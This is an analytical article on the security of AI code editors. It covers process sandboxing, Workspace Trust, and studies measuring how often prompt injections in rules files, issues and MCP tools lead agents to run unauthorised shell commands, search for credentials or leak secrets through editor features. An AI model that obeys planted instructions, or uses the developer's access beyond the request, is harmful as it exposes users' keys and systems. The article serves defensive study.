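# The attack surface of AI code editors that combine an agent, a terminal, a browser engine and extensions

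## The parts of the editor and the authority they share

An AI code editor is a program for writing software that contains a language-model agent. In the agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out by reading and changing a project's files and running commands on the developer's computer. Examples include Cursor, Windsurf and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) with GitHub Copilot. The AI features are built on a base editor, usually VS Code or a modified copy of it (a fork), which in turn runs on Electron, a framework for making desktop programs with web technology.

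*Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing* (Pasero, 2022) describes Electron as a combination of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and Node.js, which lets JavaScript open files and start other programs. According to *Cursor Agent Unauthorised System Access*, a bug report on Cursor's user forum, one installation of Cursor 1.1.6 contained VS Code 1.96.2, Electron 34.5.1, Node.js 20.19 and a browser engine, Chromium 132.

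The agent is the only new part of an AI code editor. Browser engines have had to handle hostile pages since the 1990s, and terminals have always run whatever a person typed. But now text that a stranger wrote can reach the agent, which can use the files, the terminal and the browser with the developer's authority.

### What happens during a task

Suppose a developer copies an open-source web shop from GitHub, opens it in the editor and asks the agent to repair the checkout page. The base editor first opens the project folder, or workspace, which holds the source code and often some settings files. VS Code keeps such settings in a folder named `.vscode` at the top of the project, so everyone who copies the project gets them. Some settings name programs for the editor to start, such as one that checks code for mistakes. Extensions start at about the same time. These are add-ons, many of them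 from third parties, that support a programming language, connect a debugger or change the editor's colours.

The agent sends the developer's request to the language model, along with some of the project's text. The model's reply may be a request to use a tool, for example, to read another file or change a line. The agent carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Under the defaults described in Cursor's *Agent Security* as of September 2026, the agent reads and searches files without the developer's approval. It also changes files in the workspace without approval, except for configuration files, and saves the changes straight to disk.

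The agent needs the terminal to install the shop's components and run its tests. The terminal passes commands to the operating system's shell. By default, Cursor asks the developer to approve terminal commands. A developer who tires of approving them can turn on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without asking each time, or choose a mode in between. Cursor calls these modes "best-effort guardrails".

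Once the tests pass, the agent opens the shop in a browser tab inside the editor to see whether the checkout button works. Microsoft's *Making agents practical for real-world development* (2026) presents this use of VS Code's integrated browser. If the original complaint about the button is in the company's issue tracker, the agent fetches it through an MCP server, a program that offers agents tools or data using a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. MCP servers can run on the developer's machine or elsewhere on the internet.

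By this point the agent has read project files, command output, a web page and a ticket that a customer may have written. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions that someone planted in text a model reads, and that the model then follows as if its user had given them. The weakness comes from the agent's loop, which passes both the developer's request and the stranger's text to the model as text. No mechanism inside the model reliably separates commands from material. A developer can add a standing instruction to ignore such tricks, and it may help, but Microsoft's security guide for VS Code warns that instructions "aren't an enforcement boundary".

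### Several processes, one user account

The agent, the terminal, the browser and the extensions do not all run in one process, although people often describe them that way. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from that of other processes. A running copy of VS Code consists of many processes.

Electron's *Process Model* describes a design taken from Chromium. Early browsers ran everything in a single process, so one crashing page could crash the whole browser. The Chrome team therefore gave each tab its own process to limit the harm from buggy or malicious pages. An Electron program has one main process, which starts the application, opens its windows and has full use of Node.js. Each window and each separately embedded web page gets a renderer, the process in which the browser engine draws the page and runs its scripts. The main process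 can also start utility processes, which have full use of Node.js too, to take work off the main process.

VS Code adds its own processes to these. The layout that Pasero describes, from late 2022, comes to this:

| Process | What it does | Confined by the renderer sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Main process | Starts the application and its windows | No |
| Renderer | Draws the editor's interface and web content | Yes |
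| Shared process | Does background work for all windows, such as installing extensions | No |
| Extension host, one for each window | Runs the installed extensions | No |
| Terminal processes | Run the command shells | No |

A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on what a process may read, write or contact. The table lists one, the renderer's, which Chromium supplies. According to Electron's *Process Sandboxing*, a process inside it can freely use only processor time and memory, and Electron has enabled it for renderers by default since version 20. Chromium also sandboxes some of its helper processes, such as those for audio and graphics. Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, similarly describes VS Code's interface as less privileged than its main process, shared process and extension host.

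To save a file, the script in a confined window calls one of a few functions that the developers of VS Code have exposed to it. A small piece of more privileged code, the preload script, turns the call into a message to the main process, which writes the file. Before this change, a script in a window could use Node.js directly, and Pasero reports past security problems in which attackers ran their own Node.js code from a renderer. His team began the work in early 2020 and planned to switch the sandbox on for all users during 2023. The team also stopped loading the editor's windows through the protocol for local files, because Chromium's checks on which content may access other content are looser for local files than for web pages.

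According to Electron, the renderer sandbox sharply limits the damage from a flaw in the browser engine while users wait for a fixed version. However, the sandbox only holds if the processes that receive the renderer's messages restrict which requests they carry out.

Those processes have to remain unconfined for the editor to work. When Pasero's team looked for a new place to run the extension host, its requirements included full Node.js support and the ability to start further processes, since extensions run compilers, debuggers and code checkers. The terminal also has to be able to start arbitrary programs.

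Processes with separate memory can still have the same permissions. Desktop operating systems grant access to files mainly by user account. A program that a developer starts receives the developer's permissions, and so does every program it starts in turn, unless something deliberately removes them. The extension host and the shell are therefore separate processes that act as the same user. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, the extension host has the same permissions as VS Code itself, so an extension can read and write files, make network requests and run other programs, and no per-extension permissions limit it. The security firm Trail of Bits, which had looked for ways to abuse this arrangement, describes it the same way in *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023).

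The agent has also been moving into its own process. *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) presents a self-contained process that owns the agent's sessions in VS Code. According to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, this lets an agent keep working after the developer closes the window, and lets several windows or machines follow the same session. These changes make the agent more convenient to use, but moving it into another process does not by itself reduce what it can access. According to Microsoft's security guide, an agent acts with whatever access its session has. Some editors can run the agent's commands inside an agent sandbox, which is separate from the renderer's sandbox and covers different processes.

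VS Code can run its interface on a laptop while the project is in a container or on another machine, where a remote version of the *Extension Host* runs. An attacker who compromises that remote host gains the authority of the account it runs under. If the host is a container that holds only the project, the attacker gains much less than they would from a developer's laptop.

A developer's laptop usually holds source code, often for several employers or clients, and credentials for other systems. Forever Security tested a file-reading attack on one of its own machines, and the data it obtained included SSH keys, `.env` files and npm tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). An SSH key lets its holder log in to servers and code-hosting services. Projects commonly keep passwords and access keys in `.env` files,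 and an npm token can allow its holder to publish software under the developer's name in the main public library of JavaScript packages. Many developers also keep tokens for cloud services, which an attacker could use to read a company's data or rent computers at its expense. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* lists passwords, source code and personal files among the data at risk, and warns that exposed credentials can give access to further systems. An attacker needs only the developer's ordinary account, not administrator rights, to reach this data.

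### Attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data in, get data out or make the system act. Manadhata and Wing (2011) made this idea measurable in *An Attack Surface Metric*. In an earlier, shorter statement of the metric, they describe how an attacker connects to a system through its channels (such as open network ports), calls its methods (the functions it offers) and sends or receives data items. They define the attack surface as the subset of these channels, methods and data items that an attacker can use.

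Manadhata and Wing count a method, channel or data item as a larger part of the attack surface if it has more damage potential, which is the harm an attacker could do with it, and as a smaller part if gaining the access rights needed to use it takes more effort. They estimate damage potential from the privilege with which a method runs, a channel's protocol or a data item's type, and they estimate effort from the access rights required. They then add up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data, and do not combine the three totals into a single score.

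The pair also looked for evidence that the measure tracks real security problems. They proved, within a formal model, that a system with a larger attack surface allows more sequences of operations that an adversary can use. They also compared two file-transfer programs, ProFTP and Wu-FTP, and found that Wu-FTP had the larger attack surface and appeared more often in public vulnerability bulletins. Two programs are weak evidence, and the pair admitted that their notions of damage and effort rested on intuition.

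Weighing an attacker's effort against the potential damage shows why an AI code editor can be easier to attack than its parts, even if each part, tested alone, is as secure as it was before. For example, an attacker can write a malicious README, the text file that introduces a project, with almost no effort. In a plain editor, the potential damage is small because a person reads the file and decides what to do. If an agent that can run commands reads the same file, the attacker's effort is unchanged, but the potential damage rises to whatever the developer's account can do. The same is true of a web page or an issue ticket. Anyone who could reach the terminal could already do damage with it, and the agent gives more people a way to reach it.

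A vulnerability is a particular fault, and *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that a system's attack surface does not necessarily depend on the system having vulnerabilities. The survey also warns that a smaller attack surface is not always better, since uninstalling a security program shrinks the surface but may well leave the machine worse off.

Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (Visual Studio Magazine, 2022), which is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124* is typical of the entries for AI code editors. It names the product (Cursor), the affected versions (those before 3.0.0) and the version that fixes the flaw. It also gives the consequence, which is that a malicious workspace could run local commands "in the user's context", meaning with the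 authority that the parts of the editor share.

### Trust boundaries and Workspace Trust

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests from a less trusted source must be checked before they go further. Messages from a confined renderer to the main process cross one, and a command that needs approval before it runs crosses another. Snowflake, a data-platform company, lists several for its coding application, CoCo Desktop. These include a gate that controls whether the agent runs in a folder at all and a permission mode that controls whether it asks before running tools or making edits.

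In VS Code, the outermost boundary of this sort is Workspace Trust, which restricts what a project can run until the user marks it as trusted. According to VS Code (2021), the editor asks the user because it cannot determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, whereas the user often knows.

Until the user answers, the project stays in what Microsoft calls Restricted Mode. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* goes through the features that this mode switches off or limits, and most of them are routes by which a project's own files could start a program:

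- Tasks, which are commands that a project defines for jobs such as building the software, come from the `.vscode` folder. A malicious one would reach everybody who copied the project.
- Some workspace settings hold the path of a program for the editor to run, so a changed path could make it run a different program.
- Opening a terminal can be enough to run code, because shells can execute certain files in the current folder as they start.
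- Debugging launches programs, and extensions may do so too. VS Code disables any extension whose author has not declared that it supports Restricted Mode.
- Agents do not run at all, because any file they read might contain a prompt injection.

Restricted Mode lets the user read and edit code before deciding whether to trust it. VS Code used to ask for that decision in a dialog as soon as the user opened a new folder. Since the releases that GitHub (2026) summarised in July 2026, VS Code opens new folders in Restricted Mode and shows a banner, and the user can grant trust later or not at all.

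The feature uses one prompt for a whole folder, and accepting it enables nearly everything on the list at once. The VS Code guide warns that MCP servers configured by the project can then start without another trust prompt. Trust also applies to subfolders, so a developer who trusts the folder where all downloaded projects go also trusts any project added there later. Microsoft says that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode. The prompt concerns trust in the project's authors, so accepting it does not establish whether a web page or ticket that the agent reads later can be trusted.

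Cursor inherited Workspace Trust from VS Code but ships with it turned off. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reported this in September 2025, based on research by the firm Oasis Security, and a year later Cursor's security page still listed the default as "disabled". Cursor explains there that Restricted Mode breaks the AI features, and advises people to use a basic text editor for projects they do not trust. The advice is sound, but developers have to recognise the risk before opening the folder, with no prompt to remind them. Cursor's command-line agent does show a trust prompt. On the company's forum, in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works across many folders wanted a way to stop it from appearing. The request is understandable, since answering the same prompt all day is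 a burden.

### Counting the handoffs

Workspace Trust controls entry to the editor. Inside, the parts constantly pass data and requests to one another, and the receiving part should check where each one came from. By a rough count, the four characteristic parts of an AI code editor (agent, terminal, browser engine and extensions) form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, since each can pass something to the other three. Direction matters because a command sent from the agent to the terminal needs a different check from the output that comes back.

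| From | To the agent | To the terminal | To the browser engine | To extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | A command to run | An address to open | A call to a tool that an extension supplies |
| Terminal | The output of a command | – | A page from a test server | An extension that a command installs |
| Browser engine | The text of a page | A downloaded file that a command runs | – | A message from a panel that an extension displays |
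| Extensions | The result of a tool | A command to run | The content of a panel | – |

The base editor is also a part, which supplies settings and open files to the other four and receives their requests to change files or settings. Five parts have 5 × 4 = 20 handoffs, counting each direction separately, and adding an MCP server as a sixth would bring the total to 30. In general, *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1) handoffs, so the number of handoffs grows much faster than the number of parts.

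These figures count places to check and don't measure how many vulnerabilities an editor has. A particular product may lack some of the handoffs in the table or guard them well, and a single pair may include several channels that each need their own check. Some pairs also matter more than others. By Manadhata and Wing's measure, the step from the agent to the terminal counts for far more than the one from the terminal to the browser engine, because a shell command can do anything the user can.

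Adding the agent to the terminal, browser engine and extensions doubles the number of ordered pairs of parts, from 6 to 12. Without an agent, the developer usually carried text from the browser to the terminal by reading a web page and typing or pasting a command. People sometimes pasted foolish things, but they had a chance to see them first. The agent now carries the text in two handoffs, from page to agent and from agent to shell. Each handoff can look normal, because the agent is supposed to read the page and the terminal is supposed to run the agent's command. The first handoff carries ordinary language, for which nobody has a reliable filter.

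## Planted instructions that reach the terminal (Cursor and Copilot, 2025)

An attacker can write a few sentences where an agent will read them and turn them into commands. This requires no programming error in the editor. In 2025, researchers in Singapore and China measured how often such attacks worked in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the project, the editor and the model.

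### Why a model follows text that its user did not write

The model receives the editor maker's standing instructions, the developer's request and any text from strangers as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Editors can mark where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others but does not guarantee that it always will. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, trace prompt injection to this shared sequence.

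Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker typed part of a database command into a web form, and the website pasted it into its own command. Programmers learned to prevent this reliably by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) compare the two weaknesses in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* and know of no equivalent remedy for language models.

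Planted instructions are hard to defend against because a coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files. A README often gives the command that installs a project's components, and a developer who asks the agent to set up the project wants it to run that command. The model therefore has to judge each instruction by its meaning, and an attacker can word a harmful instruction so that it seems helpful.

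Maloyan and Namiot, who published their analysis in January 2026 and drew on 78 earlier studies, classify attacks partly by how the text arrives. Four routes matter most for an AI code editor:

- A rules file contains a project's guidance for the agent, such as naming conventions. The editor presents it to the model as guidance to follow, so a malicious rules file starts with more authority than other project text.
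- READMEs, comments in source code and online documentation reach the agent as it works.
- Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue or propose a change to a public project.
- An MCP server supplies both the results of its tools and the descriptions from which the model learns what each tool does. Either can contain instructions.

Some of this text is invisible to people because GitHub does not display HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text of an issue receives them. Nakibly and Babo found such a comment in a July 2026 bug report on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The visible text was an ordinary complaint about a crash. The hidden comment instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to use its shell to copy an access token to a place from which the token could leak.

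Because the agent has a shell, it can run the planted command before a person has any answer to judge, whereas without one it could have done little more than write a strange reply.

### How the researchers tested Cursor and Copilot

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the attack. A developer instructs the editor to do a task in a codebase, using external resources such as rules files, copied repositories or MCP servers. The attacker embeds a payload in those resources. The attack succeeds if the editor executes unauthorised terminal commands while completing the task.

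For the web shop described earlier, *I*ₜ is the request to repair the checkout page, *C* is the shop's code and *R* might be a rules file that the developer downloaded to get better TypeScript. The attacker can change only *R* and has no access to the developer's machine. Because the definition depends on commands, an agent that repeats the malicious text in its answer but runs no commands counts as having resisted the attack.

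The group built a framework called AIShellJack to automate the attack. Its payloads come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques arranged by goal, and from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security tools detect those techniques. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of the Linux tests in neutral technical language, without words such as "steal", then put each one in a template that made it look like a legitimate part of the coding work. Most payloads described an action and left the agent to work out the command. The final set had 314 payloads covering 70 techniques.

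Liu and colleagues took five rules files from a public collection with more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. For each file, they searched GitHub for projects on the same subject, discarded those larger than one megabyte and chose the project with the most stars. The five projects had between 1,400 and 10,000 lines of code, written in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript.

In each run, a script opened a fresh copy of the editor, loaded a project with a poisoned rules file and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. The script recorded every command and allowed three minutes for a response. The group tested Cursor 1.2.2 on all five projects in Auto mode, in which Cursor picks the model. On the TypeScript project, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in both Cursor and Copilot. They ran each of the 314 payloads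 once in each of these nine combinations, for a total of 2,826 runs.

A program measured success by comparing the expected command with the commands the agent ran. It treated interchangeable tools as equivalent and ignored routine preparation such as creating a folder. A run counted as a success if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if any matching part went beyond routine preparation.

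This is a loose standard, so two researchers checked 339 randomly chosen runs by hand. The program had identified successes with 99.1% accuracy, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share held everywhere, the top success rate of 84% would fall to about 75% when counting only completed attacks.

### Results by editor, model and goal

In Cursor's Auto mode, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. On the TypeScript project, the editors and models compared as follows:

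| Model | Cursor 1.2.2 | Copilot in VS Code 1.102 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the editor (Auto) | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues also give 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, but only 73.9% fits their breakdown of that combination's failures.

Copilot resisted the attacks better than Cursor with both models. Since the models were the same, the editors probably accounted for some of the difference, perhaps through their built-in instructions or the way they present a rules file to the model. Both products are closed, so the group could not determine which. Gemini followed more of the attacks than Claude in Cursor but fewer in Copilot, so knowing which model an editor uses is not enough to predict how well it will resist.

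The results by attack goal cover all five projects in Cursor's Auto mode. Some payloads count under more than one goal.

| Goal | Payloads | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access: getting into a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery: learning about the machine | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact: damaging or disrupting it | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control: communicating with the attacker | 17 | 80.0% |
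| Collection: gathering data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution: running malicious code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation: gaining higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential access: finding passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion: avoiding detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence: keeping access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration: sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Discovery has one of the highest rates and is the goal closest to an agent's normal work, since agents constantly list folders and look for files. Exfiltration has the lowest rate, though that rate is based on only nine payloads. Maloyan and Namiot misreport these results. They give 84% as the rate for exfiltration and 41% for persistence, but those figures are the highest and lowest rates across projects, editors and models. Their paper also counts 42 attack techniques in one place and 31 in another, so it is more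 useful as an overview of the attacks than as a source of numbers.

The agents sometimes improved on the attacker's instructions. When a payload described a search for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then only the users' home folders, and finally listed the contents of the folder where such credentials are normally stored. The agent adapted the search to the machine it was running on, which someone writing an ordinary malicious script has to plan for in advance.

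The researchers took 20 of the payloads and varied the wording of the developer's request and of the text around the payload. With each of five versions of the request, 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded, even when the request did not mention the rules file or concerned a different task. With five versions of the surrounding text, the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19. Developers therefore gain little from phrasing requests carefully, but attackers have a strong reason to try several wordings.

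### What the test conditions favoured

Auto-run was on, with no restrictions on commands. Under Cursor's defaults, the developer would have been asked to approve the command before it ran, so the rates describe what agents try to do for someone who approves everything. Liu and colleagues reply that many developers turn auto-run on. They also tested a variant on the Python project, with a payload instructing the agent to put the command in the program's source code. The agent's code contained the malicious pattern in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%), and a developer who later ran the program would also run the command.

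That variant shows that restricting the terminal alone is not enough, because an agent's file changes can also cause commands to run. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against a developer who reviews the changes, since no people took part. How much approval prompts help in practice depends on what they cover and how carefully people read them.

The choice of rules files matters more for interpreting the result. Agents are meant to follow rules files, and the standard request in the test told the agent to do so. An agent that ran the planted command was, in a sense, doing what its user had asked. The experiment therefore measured how far agents obey a source they have good reason to trust. The formal definition also covers copied repositories and MCP servers, but the group tested neither, and its rates should not be applied to an issue or a web page. The danger from rules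 files is still realistic, because developers do download them from strangers.

The models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released several successors. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, a follow-up from May 2026, repeats the range of 41% to 84% and calls the weakness a fundamental architectural flaw. The architecture has stayed the same, since instructions and data still share one stream, but the rates may differ for newer models.

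The payloads used plain language, without disguise, and the researchers tried each only once per combination. These conditions worked against the attacker, who could otherwise rewrite a payload for a particular victim until it worked.

### Resistance figures from 2026

Published attack success rates for 2026 range from 0% to 100%, and most cannot be compared with one another or with the 2025 results. The lowest come mainly from system cards, in which model developers describe a new model's tests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack its Claude Opus 4.6 model in a constrained coding environment failed, according to VentureBeat. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

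Digital Applied (2026) gives coding injection rates from the June 2026 card of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In these tests, an adaptive attacker, which changes its text in response to the model's behaviour, made 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6. The model may have become weaker or the test harder, and it is impossible to tell which from the two percentages alone. Anthropic does change its tests, and it based part of its claim that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 on a new benchmark.

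The most recent system card figures in this group are from July 2026 and cover Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The test covers prompt injection in general, so it doesn't give a separate rate for coding.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also reports a low rate from a public competition, where contestants succeeded in 2.51% of their chats with coding agents (interval 2.41% to 2.62%). The standard was stricter than AIShellJack's because an attack had to pass every judge that applied to its scenario, which could mean hiding the injection from the user as well as causing the harmful action. The paper suggests that attacks in the coding scenarios may also have been easy for the models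 to resist, because the scenarios opened with authentic agent transcripts that may resemble the models' safety training.

Attacks designed specifically for coding agents had much higher success rates. *CARI* (2026), which tests an attack called Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, reports success in 61.3% of runs against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent, GPT-5.4-mini followed 84.7% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 98.0%. As with Cursor and Copilot, the software around the model made a large difference.

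The averages in *CARI* also combine very different results. Collecting the machine's IP address worked every time, while adding a false SSH key never worked in Codex or Claude Code. The attacks whose success rates fell most contained openly security-related commands or file paths, so the agents may have been reacting to the wording rather than the action.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) shows that a model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 multi-step attacks in a web browser, but followed up to 100% of attacks planted in skills, which are packaged instructions for an agent. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where researchers have attacked them most. I would not count the browser result as evidence that a code editor is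 safe, because rules files, like skills, reach the agent as guidance it should follow.

The benchmark in *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) is not directly comparable with these studies because it tested malicious code rather than instructions addressed to the agent. It planted the code in 20 real repositories and let the agents work without approval. With Codex running GPT-5.4, the code stole a planted secret in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. A person who ran those tests without reading them would have lost the secret too. Security rules in the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

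Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text and confirmed 43 real attacks on other people's agents. They then gave each attack to five models with simulated tools and recorded one response from each. They counted an action only if the same model did not also take it without the hidden text. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight (19%).

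These results are encouraging, but with no successes in 43 trials, the true success rate could still be several per cent. Opus 5.5 also returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which stopped both the attack and the legitimate task. The attackers may also have made little effort to defeat these particular models.

None of these figures comes from rerunning AIShellJack's payloads in a current version of Cursor or Copilot, so the difference between 84% in 2025 and 0.41% in 2026 doesn't show a trend. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that leading models now resist many known and crude attacks, but instructions that resemble legitimate guidance still work in some products. Injection filters have a similar limit. Maloyan and Namiot collect results for six filters with reported bypass rates below 12%, which adaptive attackers then bypassed 78% to 93% of the time.

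### What a low rate means over many exposures

Even a low success rate can matter if an agent reads enough malicious texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 20 of them and has a 5% chance of following each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it follows at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Independence means that the result of one exposure doesn't affect the others. Suppose instead that one malicious text in twenty always works on this model and the rest never do. The success rate for a randomly chosen text is still 5%, but an agent that reads the same text 20 times also has only a 5% chance of ever following it, because every reading has the same result as the first.

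Real measurements fall between these cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The shortfall suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others, so repeated attempts on them helped little.

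The error can also go in the opposite direction, because an attacker who learns from failures makes each attempt more likely to work than the last. Attackers can make many attempts privately, on their own copy of the editor, and publish only the wording that succeeded.

The assumption also hides how harm is distributed among users. If 1,000 developers each faced an independent 5% risk, about 50 would be compromised. If they all downloaded the same rules file and used the same model, the average might still be 50, but the actual number would probably be near zero or near 1,000.

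Most developers would be unlikely to encounter twenty malicious texts. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, although they searched only for hidden text and left out rules files. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, so an agent that reads public issues for one of those projects faces a much higher risk than average.

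## Old editor features triggered by the agent's file writes (more than ten products, 2025)

An agent can make a program run without using the terminal. The base editor constantly reads a project's files and acts on some of them, so an agent that can only edit files can still trigger those actions. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 vulnerabilities that combine prompt injection with ordinary editor features.

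Marzouk found the vulnerabilities over about six months, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Twenty-four of them have CVEs. The vulnerabilities affect more than ten products, including the editors Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro and Zed, and assistants that developers add to an existing editor, such as GitHub Copilot, Roo Code, Cline and Junie.

### What it means that every product failed

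Marzouk told The Hacker News that his most surprising finding was that his attacks affected every AI code editor he tested. One working attack is enough to count a product as vulnerable, so this doesn't mean that every attack worked in every product. The 100% is a share of products and can't be compared with the success rates that Liu and colleagues measured in Cursor and Copilot, which are based on how often an agent obeyed a planted instruction.

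The products were also not a random sample. The Hacker News calls them popular but does not say how Marzouk chose them. Testing popular products makes sense for a researcher who wants the fixes to reach many people, but the results reveal little about a small editor with an unusually cautious design.

Even in a random sample, finding all ten editors vulnerable would be compatible with a quarter of all such editors being safe. If a share *p* of all such editors were vulnerable, the chance that ten random picks would all be vulnerable is *p*¹⁰, which is below 5% only if *p* is below about 74%.

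The evidence is weaker than the number of products suggests because they share so much code. Of the eight named above, Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are forks of VS Code, while Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run inside it as extensions. Junie runs in JetBrains editors, and Zed is a separate editor. One risky feature in VS Code can therefore be counted six times. With three independent base editors instead of ten products, the same calculation gives a limit of about 37%.

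However, the shared code supports Marzouk's explanation. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a summary of an interview with him, traces the vulnerabilities to the base editor these products share. Marzouk works at Microsoft, which makes both VS Code and Copilot.

### A chain with three links

Each attack begins with a prompt injection. The agent then uses one of its tools, usually to edit a file, which the editor allows without asking the user. Finally, a feature of the base editor reacts to the changed file by contacting a server or starting a program. The tool and the feature can both work as their programmers intended.

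Earlier attacks on coding agents usually relied on the agent's own tools or configuration rather than on old editor features. Some exploited a faulty tool, such as one that could read files outside its permitted folder. Others made the agent rewrite its configuration, for example to add an MCP server the attacker controlled.

Two flaws that Cursor fixed in version 1.3.9 show how similar attacks on old and new features can be. CVELogic's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) describes CVE-2025-54135, in which the agent creates a file that configures MCP servers. In CVE-2025-54130, it creates a settings file for the base editor. Both flaws arose because Cursor required approval for some changes to sensitive files but not for others. The agent's own MCP support reads the first file, while code inherited from VS Code reads the second. A company that reviews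 only the AI features it has added could therefore find the MCP flaw and miss the settings flaw.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a review of this sort, which looked for agent tools that can run code or expose confidential information, since attackers would probably target them. By Marzouk's argument, a plain file-editing tool belongs on that list because the editor may run code or expose such information when the file changes, even though the tool itself does neither.

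In this chain, the model follows a planted instruction only some of the time, but the editor handles a settings file the same way every time. If the model follows the instruction with probability *p* and nobody has to approve the edit, the whole chain succeeds with a probability of about *p*. Training the model to resist such instructions lowers *p*. Changing the editor so that the feature no longer reacts makes the chain fail whatever the value of *p*, which is a good reason to repair the editor as well as train the model. However, it is difficult to find all the features that need repair.

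### A data file that makes the editor contact a server

Many projects keep settings and data in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain. The editor downloads the schema and uses it to suggest names, explain fields and point out mistakes.

A web address can carry information to the server that receives the request, so even downloading a public document can leak data. If a hijacked agent has read a secret and can choose the address, the editor may send the secret to the attacker during a routine download, without the agent itself contacting the server.

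*CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (June 2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw in Cursor. The editor made these requests by default, without the user's confirmation. Cursor turned the downloads off by default in version 0.51.0. According to Resilient Cyber, Marzouk's tests still produced leaks with approval controls and a preview of the agent's changes switched on.

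In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer complains that Cursor's fix removed suggestions and explanations even for the basic files that most JavaScript projects contain. VS Code offers a better compromise, a list of trusted domains from which the editor may download schemas. *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, a feature request, makes the same complaint and asks Cursor to adopt VS Code's list. As of mid-2026, Cursor had not done so, and a member of its team could not give a date.

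The employee suggested leaving downloads off except in trusted projects. The developer objected that a hijacked agent could still read any file the user's account can reach and send it out through the trusted project. The employee agreed that the switch was "not a full security control". The inconvenience is also a security problem, because a developer who finds coding without the feature "truly horrible" has a strong incentive to turn it back on.

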